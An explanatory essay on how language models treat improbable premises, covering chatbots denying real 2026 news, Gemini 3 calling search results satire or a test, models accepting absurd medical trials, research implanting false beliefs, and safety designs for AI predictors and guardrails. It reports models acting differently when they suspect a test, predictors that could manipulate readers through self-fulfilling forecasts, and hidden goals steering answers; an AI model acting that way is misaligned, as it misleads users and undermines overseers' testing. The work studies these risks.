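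Some of the difficulty in these tests may also come from novelty, since false statements are usually unfamiliar. Joishy and colleagues tested this by replacing the categories in syllogisms with random strings such as "nsjf", which are unfamiliar but don't contradict anything. Accuracy on these syllogisms was lower than on ones that agreed with the facts but higher than on ones that conflicted with them, so conflict causes errors of its own, at least in syllogisms. But in the tasks that Wu and colleagues altered, performance depended partly on how common the altered assumption was, which suggests that familiarity matters too.

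A more direct test would ask a language model to suppose an event that happened after its training data ends and to which it assigns a very low probability, then compare its predictions with what followed. The cyclone experiment used real storms in much the same way. There would be few such events, and they might not be typical of improbable premises. The test would also work only for conditioning, since later events can't show what would have happened under a subjunctive supposition.

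## Whether language models accept an improbable premise asserted as fact

When an operator tells a language model as fact, rather than as a hypothetical, that all three backup pumps have failed, the model has to judge whether the statement is true before it can recommend an action. It can revise its picture of the plant or conclude that the speaker is mistaken, joking, writing fiction or testing it.

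Under Bayes' rule, whether a model should accept an improbable premise depends partly on how often the source makes false reports. In the earlier example, the probability that all three pumps fail together was about one in a million. If operators always report such a failure, but also report it by mistake or as a joke on one in 10,000 occasions when the pumps are fine, a report makes the failure only about 1 percent probable. If a monitoring system also always reports the failure, but raises a false alarm on only one in 100 million occasions, its report makes the failure about 99 percent probable. The model should doubt the first report and accept the second, although the premise was equally improbable beforehand.

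Language models have both denied real events that users told them about and accepted medical evidence that no doctor would take seriously.

### Denying real news

On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen". CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), by a journalism research centre at Columbia University, quotes this answer and a similar one from Perplexity, an AI search engine, which suggested that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right. Republic World (2026) put a similar question to four chatbots at about the same time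 and found that most answered correctly from the web, while ChatGPT's answer was ambiguous.

WIRED called the wrong answers expected behaviour, because the training data for its version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. The cutoff explains why the model had no record of the event, but not why it denied that the event happened. Data from 2024 can't show what happened in 2026, so a model without other information should have said that it didn't know. Models differ in how often they decline to answer such questions. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about news events after their training data ended, and the share of questions they refused to answer ranged from 13 percent for one small Gemma model to 99 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cutoff does make models less accurate about newer claims. In *RealFactBench* (2025), a test of fact-checking, GPT-4o judged 70 percent of older claims correctly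 but only 49 percent of newer ones.

The more immediate cause was that ChatGPT didn't search the web. When the Columbia researchers gave it WIRED's question again on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI probably didn't retrain the model in two days, so CJR blames the automated system that decides when to search. CJR calls the failure a product defect, since OpenAI advertises up-to-date answers. Two more days of news coverage had appeared by the retest, so the comparison wasn't perfect, but other chatbots had found enough coverage on the first day.

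It is harder to tell how much the event's improbability mattered. It may have contributed to the lack of a search. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which can lead it to use fewer resources on an answer. If the question looked fraudulent because its premise was so unlikely, the system did less checking on a question that especially needed it. But a model can also get much less surprising recent events wrong. Three days after the raid, Earp (2026), in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, asked ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the prize. ChatGPT made a false claim about this recent history and then stuck to it.

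### Doubting the search results

Google's Gemini 3, from November 2025, treated real events as doubtful even after searching for them, which is a clearer example of the effect a low prior probability can have.

When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy first tried Gemini 3, it had no internet access and its training data ended in 2024. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accused him of trickery when he said it was 2025. He showed it news articles and images from that year, but it dismissed them as fabricated, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. It accepted the date once it could search the internet. Another user, who writes a nonfiction newsletter about AI, describes in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* how the model's reasoning treated a draft about recent events as fiction.

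Search results did not always lead a model to accept an improbable premise. The February 2026 post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes Gemini's reasoning about who led the US Department of War. The search results mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president, which Gemini described as something that "screams alternate reality or satire". For another question, it concluded that the results were probably simulated and that someone was testing it. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, because it went along with what it took to be a scenario.

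Most of these errors follow from one mistaken assumption about the date. A model that assumes it is still 2024 will treat a news report from 2026 as fiction, a forecast or a test. But companies release models months after the training data end, and people keep using them long afterward. A model that isn't given the date should therefore expect the present to be well beyond its last data and some of the news to be surprising. One reader of the post suggested that Google could train this expectation into the model.

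The suspicion of a test is more reasonable, because researchers often do give models invented evidence.

### Accepting absurd evidence

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested whether models notice when medical evidence is absurd. They started with 203 questions based on Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of clinical trials. Each question asks whether some outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and comes with reports of the relevant trials. The researchers then replaced the name of the treatment, in both the question and the trials, with one of the following:

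- a made-up word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment, usually for a different condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a toxic or illegal substance, such as mustard gas or heroin

This produced 809 altered questions. The researchers gave them to nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain".

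When the researchers left out the trials, the models answered "uncertain" more often, so they could sometimes tell that a treatment was implausible. With the trials included, they answered much as they had for the real treatment. In one altered trial, adults with HIV in South Africa were offered "ladder" instead of immediate drug treatment. Llama 3.1 8B reported that the ladder group did better, with 80 percent starting HIV drugs within 12 months, compared with 72 percent of the other group.

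Telling the models to act as an experienced clinician made no difference. Telling them to question the plausibility of the evidence made them answer "uncertain" more often, but every model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was still less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and neither did a model with extra medical training.

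The models' written reasoning rarely identified the problem either. Once the trials were included, explicit statements that a treatment was implausible almost disappeared, and up to 80 percent of responses about toxic substances expressed no hesitation. Sometimes a model reinterpreted the strange word instead. One response suggested that "SIM card" might mean some flat, possibly absorbable material.

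Mo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell everyday objects from medical treatments by the internal activity of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. At first the activity for "toaster" resembled that for an object, but after about six mentions in the altered trials it consistently resembled that for a treatment. Random sentences from medical trials with "toaster" inserted did not have the same effect, so the change depended on text that consistently described the toaster as a treatment.

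The researchers tried two remedies on two small models. In one, a second model flagged implausible evidence. In the other, the model answered from its own knowledge before seeing the trials. Both remedies made the models somewhat better at recognizing the problem, but the models' answers still tended to follow the evidence.

Trusting the trials in this experiment was reasonable in many cases, because a made-up word looks like the name of a new drug and doctors sometimes find new uses for old treatments. It is more worrying that the models responded in much the same way to bowling balls and mustard gas. Even there, "higher" may accurately describe what the trials report, and it may also be true of the original treatment that the altered word replaced. But a careful reader would point out that something is wrong with the text, which the models seldom did. The models date from 2024 and 2025,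 so newer ones may do better.

### Training a model to believe something false

Some researchers want models to accept false premises. A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in normal use, so it would help if testers could make it believe the situation was real. "Believe" here means little more than that the model behaves as if something were true. This research also shows how the strength of a model's prior knowledge affects what it will accept.

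Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They compared three methods: stating the fact in a persuasive prompt, editing the parts of the network that store related facts, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true. Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. The description answered questions that the premise alone leaves open, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of the year.

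The researchers tested whether the model used each fact when working out something else. For example, after the model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. The model used most facts in such tasks after prompting or document training, but not after direct editing. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about the fact almost as well as one trained on varied documents, but was much worse at applying it elsewhere.

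Beliefs given to the model in a prompt often collapsed when another model argued against them or when the researchers told the model to answer from first principles. Beliefs instilled by training on documents mostly survived these challenges, and longer reasoning did little to weaken them. The exceptions were false claims that contradict basic knowledge. After training on documents that said gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, the model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

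Before any training, the researchers used a multiple-choice test to measure how probable the model considered each false answer. That probability predicted fairly well how firmly the model would later hold the false belief, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most measures. To that extent, the model behaved like a Bayesian, needing more evidence for less probable claims.

The model was much less Bayesian about where the evidence came from. Whether the documents cited well-known institutions, fictional ones or none at all made no difference. All 40,000 documents also came from the same description, so a reader who knew this would count them as roughly one source. Thirty independent documents that each doubled the odds of a claim would overcome odds of a billion to one against it, but thirty copies of one source should double the odds only once.

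Training a separate model for each fact is expensive. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) therefore tried to train one model that would believe any statement in a marked section of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, stating each fact in the marked section before its document, and then tested the model on new facts. Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that use the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt.

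On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model sometimes gave answers that agreed with a false fact, but almost always mentioned the fact's source. The researchers also estimated which words the models' internal activity corresponded to. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in the original model when the prompt contained a false fact. In the trained model, they were about as rare as when it recalled true facts.

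The trained model could also work out the consequences of a premise. When the prompt stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995 and a user asked how old the company was, the model assumed the year was 2023, subtracted 1995, and answered 28.

The table compares the two studies by type of fact. The examples come from Slocum and colleagues.

| The false fact... | Example | After training on documents about it | When stated in the specially trained model's prompt |
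|---|---|---|---|
| concerns an event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Firm, and internally indistinguishable from true facts | Model often names the prompt as its source |
| changes a known recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Firm, and sometimes indistinguishable from true facts | Model works out consequences almost as often as after document training |
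| is a plausible technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly firm, but internally distinguishable | Same, but weaker when challenged |
| contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Used in some tasks and rejected in others | Used for consequences, but weakest when challenged |

Events dated after the end of the training data were the easiest to implant with documents, because nothing the model had learned contradicted them. But they were among the hardest to implant with the method that used prompts. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model had no knowledge of these events, so it attributed them to the prompt. Their measure counts this as a failure, but the attribution is correct, because the model couldn't have learned about later events from its training data.

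After similar training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90 percent of the false facts, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 percent of cases. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the smaller model for using facts without naming their source, which raised its belief rate further. They warn that this reward may have taught the model only to stop mentioning the prompt.

### Accepting, rejecting and checking

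The right response to an improbable claim depends on what else could explain why someone made it. Suppose a model gives a one in 1,000 probability to Maduro's capture at some point since its training data ended, and users are 1,000 times as likely to ask about the capture if it has happened. A single question then raises the probability to about 1/2. At that probability, the model should neither deny the capture nor accept it without checking. A quick search would normally settle the question, because many separate news organisations are unlikely to invent the same event.

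The toaster trials are different because they all come from the same prompt. It is far more likely that someone altered the text than that toasters cure disease, and someone altering the text could add ten such trials as easily as one. More trials in the prompt therefore can't make the treatment much more credible, just as more correct guesses couldn't establish Stewart's telepathy. A search outside the prompt could help here too, by finding the original trials.

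Making models less likely to accept improbable claims would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. A model that gives more weight to its prior knowledge than to its context will reject the claim that a toaster is a medical treatment, but it will also reject news from Caracas of an attack on the country. If it always relies on its context, it will accept both. To tell such cases apart, models need to consider who supplied the information, whether its sources are independent and whether the claim concerns something that could have changed since training. A country can be attacked in any year, but a toaster could become a medical treatment only through a very strange discovery.

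A model can often answer a question based on an improbable premise without accepting the premise as true. It could report that the toaster group did better in these trials, but add that "toaster" is probably an error and that nobody should act on the result. Mo and colleagues don't prescribe a single correct response. They acknowledge that models should usually follow the evidence they receive, but think a model should question improbable evidence as a healthcare provider would.

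Tests complicate this, because a model that often encounters invented premises has good reason to suspect that the next one is invented too. Sutradhar and Roger tried using their method to change whether a model thought it was being tested, but their first attempt showed no clear advantage over putting the same text in an ordinary prompt. Even a model that strongly suspects a test should consider what happens if it is wrong. Someone may get hurt if it dismisses a real emergency as an exercise, whereas treating an exercise as real usually does much less harm.

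The same applies to the operator's report about the pumps. If there is only a 1 percent chance that the pumps have failed, the model shouldn't recommend an emergency shutdown based on the report alone, unless waiting would be extremely dangerous. But it should tell the operator to check the pumps immediately and explain what to do if they have failed.

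## AI predictors queried about unlikely circumstances

If an AI predictor tells engineers that their backup pumps will fail next month, they will probably repair the pumps, making the prediction false. A prediction can also make itself true. If a trusted predictor announces that a share price will fall, investors may sell and cause the fall. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, worry about predictors that take this effect into account. Several predictions might each come true if published, and a predictor built only for accuracy would favour the one that led to the most predictable outcome, even if that outcome was bad for people.

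One safety measure is to ask an AI predictor what would happen if nobody read its answer. People nearly always read the answers they ask for, so this measure depends on the predictor reasoning well from an improbable premise.

### Hiding one answer in a thousand

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make the premise true occasionally. An oracle, in this context, is an AI that only answers questions. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

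1. People ask about a quantity F that they can measure later, such as a company's profit in three months. The oracle gives an answer, o.
2. With a small probability ε, a random event called an erasure hides the answer.
3. After an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and gives the oracle a score, such as −(F − o)².
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

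The oracle's expected reward is ε times its average score after an erasure, so its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it gets no reward when someone reads its answer. This assumes that it can't tamper with the scoring system and that later questions don't affect how it answers.

Like an agent's exploration, erasure gives an otherwise neglected case a positive probability. Because erasures are chosen at random, an erasure isn't evidence of anything else, such as a broken machine or careless staff. Conditioning on an erasure therefore gives the same answer as supposing subjunctively that one had occurred.

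The oracle learns nothing from most episodes. With ε = 0.001, a million episodes yield about a thousand scored answers. Raising ε to 0.1 would yield about 100,000, but people would lose a tenth of the answers they asked for. If ε were one in a million, people would lose almost no answers, but the oracle would get about one score.

Mistakes about a rare condition usually add little to the training loss, but they make up all of it when only the erased episodes are scored. The δ/P(B) bound is therefore less of a concern than the shortage of examples. A thousand scores are plenty if the question is always the same, but not if every question is unrelated to the others. Each erasure can provide more scores if the oracle answers several questions per episode. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, as a worst case for safety, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and such an oracle might need few examples.

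In a test of the counterfactual oracle, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was published, the company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the predicted profit. The network learned only from episodes in which its prediction was erased before anyone read it, and its error on those fell to zero. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the prediction, it therefore predicted 6, but publishing that prediction raised the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but training on erased episodes did not reward that answer.

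An investor might prefer to know the actual profit, but for warnings the oracle's answer is more useful, because engineers want to know what will happen to the pumps if they do nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the similar point that a prediction of a future risk should ideally prevent itself from coming true.

The design also restricts what people can ask and do. The question "Will this medical treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. People also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might predict this and describe a world in which people read the second one's answer. They would need a prediction for the case in which both answers are hidden, which has a probability of only one in a million if each oracle has an ε of 0.001.

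*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the oracle's internal planning model. People then lose no answers, but they also can't check the model's predictions about what happens after an erasure against a real case.

### What an unlikely prompt is evidence of

Hubinger and colleagues consider a more ambitious use of predictors: obtaining work that nobody has done yet. The user prompts a language model as though a text containing that work already existed, and the model predicts how the text continues. When they gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they labelled the same heading as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, it wrote a report presenting a purported solution.

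The model can condition only on observations, such as the existence of a document, not on the fact that researchers have solved the problem. The document might be a joke, a story, or a prompt that someone wrote to get a prediction, in which case the model could just continue the prompt. An AI might also have written it. Hubinger and colleagues compare this last possibility to an exceptionally strong game of chess, which in 1990 would have been evidence of exceptional human players but by 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer.

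An AI author is the most dangerous possibility, because the AI might be hostile. Suppose the model gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ to researchers publishing a full solution this year, and 10⁻⁴ to a hostile AI that already exists and would publish a fake one. Given the document, the probability of the hostile AI is

10⁻⁴ / (10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.99

A premise is unsafe if it is less probable than a hostile AI already existing that could have faked the prompt. An accurate predictor should then write what it thinks that AI would write, which could manipulate the reader even if the predictor is much less intelligent than the AI it imitates. Adding expert endorsements to the prompt doesn't help if the AI could fake those too.

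The evidence for this concern is mostly theoretical. GPT-3.5 credited "an AI writer" at the end of one of its own articles about AI, but named a person when asked for the author at the beginning. It also often judged news articles inauthentic when their dates were changed to after 2022, but it was inconsistent, and could reject an article dated 2050 yet accept the same article dated 2100. Gemini 3 dismissed real news as satire or a test, which is a clearer example of a model inferring a strange cause, though not a hostile one.

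### Remedies and their limits

Fiction is probably the easiest explanation to exclude. The prompt can specify that the document stayed online for several days, didn't appear on 1 April and received detailed technical reviews. Developers can also label training texts with their true dates and web addresses, so a prompt can specify a reliable source. But each added detail makes the premise less probable and brings it closer to the floor.

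Developers could use a second model to reject prompts that look artificial, so that the predictor is less likely to recognise them. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would work, because some things are easier to check than to produce. For instance, a model can check the factors of a very large number by multiplying them, but developers may be unable to find those factors to put in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues are more hopeful about training a model to predict what would follow if the prompt were real, even when it detects that the prompt is artificial. Companies need to train models to do this anyway to make useful products.

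Developers could also remove from the training data the information that makes the premise implausible. The premise is then no longer improbable for the model, unless the model learns to predict how developers filter the data.

Avoiding AI authors is harder. The premise can be one that makes powerful AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories or a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. This reduces the chance that someone will build a hostile AI later, but not the chance that one already exists and is faking the evidence. The model might also assign nuclear war a far lower probability than we do, which would put that premise below the floor.

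Training only on older texts would lower the probability below which queries become unreliable, because hostile AI was less likely to exist then, but it would also leave the model with less data. If the training data includes newer texts, a query about a different past contradicts what the model has learned. A model that knows there was no nuclear war in 2020 might treat a report of one as fiction or manipulation.

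Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model would learn never to predict it. They would have to remove all of it, because any that remained would be a counterexample. Even then, a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest dividing a large task among many separate prompts, each with a fairly likely premise. The results can't serve as premises for further prompts, since a year's research appearing overnight is much less likely than the same research appearing after a year. The risk also grows with the number of prompts. If each answer independently has probability p of imitating a hostile AI, about one in every 1/p answers will do so on average.

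Their simplest advice is to ask for less, by trying gradually less likely prompts and stopping when the answers no longer improve. They accept that conditioning can't safely produce work that no conceivable group of people could do, because the model would almost certainly attribute such work to an AI.

One proposal for dealing with self-fulfilling predictions adapts the idea of erasure. People commit in advance to ignoring the model's output if a random number generator produces a certain number, and the prompt states that it did. This is less suspicious than people ignoring a powerful predictor for no reason, but the model may treat the number as evidence that a hostile AI rigged the generator. The table shows the probability of rigging once the number has appeared, assuming that the model's prior probability is 1 in 10,000 and that a rigged generator always produces the required number.

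| Chance of the number from a fair generator | Probability of rigging, given the number |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 1 in a million | 0.99 |

A more probable condition is therefore both less suspicious and easier to learn about. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle also benefits from training on real erasures, from which it would learn that the world usually carries on as normal after one. Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about their own version, partly because people may still read the outputs of other AIs that predict what this one would have said. They are more hopeful about premises that exclude powerful AI altogether.

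### The undefined conditional probability problem

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a predictor called Scientist AI, which would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, users could ask it to assume that its output has no influence, for example because the system immediately deletes it. The assumption can be false, but it must be consistent with what the AI has learned.

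If the AI gives the assumption a probability of zero, the ratio formula gives 0/0, and every answer satisfies the training objective equally well. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare this to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. Besides inaccuracy, they are concerned that if several answers are equally correct, a hidden goal inside the AI could determine which one it gives, and so influence the world without any penalty in training.

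The "undefined conditional probability problem" arises when a query's assumption contradicts the training data outright. Suppose the data record that engineers read all of last year's predictions. Asking what would have happened last year if nobody had read them could then contradict the data, but asking the same about tomorrow's prediction would not.

The first remedy is to ask only consistent questions. Another suggested remedy is to have a second copy of the AI judge whether showing people the first copy's answer would cause harm. The second copy has an easier task because people reading an answer is an ordinary event. But it checks for harm, not accuracy, so an arbitrary answer would pass if it seemed harmless.

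A guardrail, a check on what the AI may answer, can also reject questions with impossible premises. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues would let it reject extremely improbable premises too, because numerical errors or loopholes could affect the answers. They don't specify a threshold. Suppose the AI is asked to make a prediction on the premise that its output will be deleted unread, which is meant to make the prediction safe. If the AI assigns this premise a probability of one in a million, a threshold of one in 100,000 would block the question. Deleting one output in a thousand at random, as in the counterfactual oracle, would keep the premise above that threshold.

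### What the 2026 version assumes and proves

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal account of Scientist AI. The predictor learns to approximate the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian would have after updating a prior on a fixed set of data. These probabilities are uniquely defined whenever the premise and the data together have a positive prior probability. The theory requires them to be the training objective's only optimum for every question in a chosen family. This requirement presupposes that no premise in the family has probability zero, so the theory doesn't cover the case where the probabilities are undefined.

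It also treats the release of a prediction as an intervention. To predict what happens if the system withholds an answer, the predictor supposes that an intervention sets the output to "no prediction". This may change its beliefs about the future but not about the past, so a withheld answer is not evidence of a hostile AI or a rigged generator, however rare it is. The predictor has to learn to reason this way, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest training it on examples that include small, deliberately created cases in which predictions affect outcomes. They leave the full formal treatment to future work.

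This system, unlike the counterfactual oracle, is meant to release predictions that remain correct after people read them. For the company that would otherwise earn 6, it would predict 10.5. If several predictions would each come true if released, software outside the predictor chooses among them using explicit rules that people can inspect. A guardrail then compares the probability of a specified harm with and without the prediction's release, and withholds the prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much.

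All this depends on the predictor accurately answering what would happen in each case. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the share of questions with large errors approaches zero with enough training. They weight each question by how often people or software ask it after training, and acknowledge that the predictor may remain overconfident on rare questions.

Questions about an improbable premise can be common. The system might almost never withhold a prediction, but each time it considers releasing one, its guardrail checks what would happen if the system withheld it. The assumption therefore covers this premise better than one that people seldom ask about. Training must also give questions about harm a minimum total weight, although any single question may still get very little.

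The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above a chosen limit even with the guardrail. That probability is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

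The proof takes only a few lines, but it is harder to show that C × R is small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that nothing in training rewards such coordination. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, which requires 10,000 wrong safety judgements. If each judgement independently had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of all of them being wrong would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Like the three pumps, the judgements could all fail for one shared reason, such as a misunderstanding of an unusual situation.

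The theorem doesn't limit the error in any particular conditional probability. It also doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and most errors about rare premises arise this way.

### How probable the condition is, and whether training includes it

| Proposal | Probability of the condition | Whether training includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and O'Rourke | ε, which the designers choose | Yes, and only these episodes count |
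| Hubinger and colleagues | Whatever the model assigns, and usually lower for more ambitious requests | Not normally, though developers can filter the data to make it more plausible |
| Bengio, Cohen and colleagues | Must be above zero, and perhaps above a threshold | Not required |
| Bengio, Richardson and colleagues | Above zero for ordinary premises; withholding is an intervention, so its own probability doesn't matter | Small created examples, and a minimum weight for questions about harm |

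Only the counterfactual oracle is scored on what happened when its condition was true. The other proposals rely on the predictor to generalise correctly from different situations. This may work well for a withheld profit forecast but badly for predictions about a world recovering from nuclear war.

The 2026 design could withhold a small random share of its predictions, as the oracle does, so that people could compare them with what happened. Using the results to choose between versions of the predictor would break the rule against rewarding it for the effects of its answers, but developers could add them to the data for a later training run as ordinary observations.
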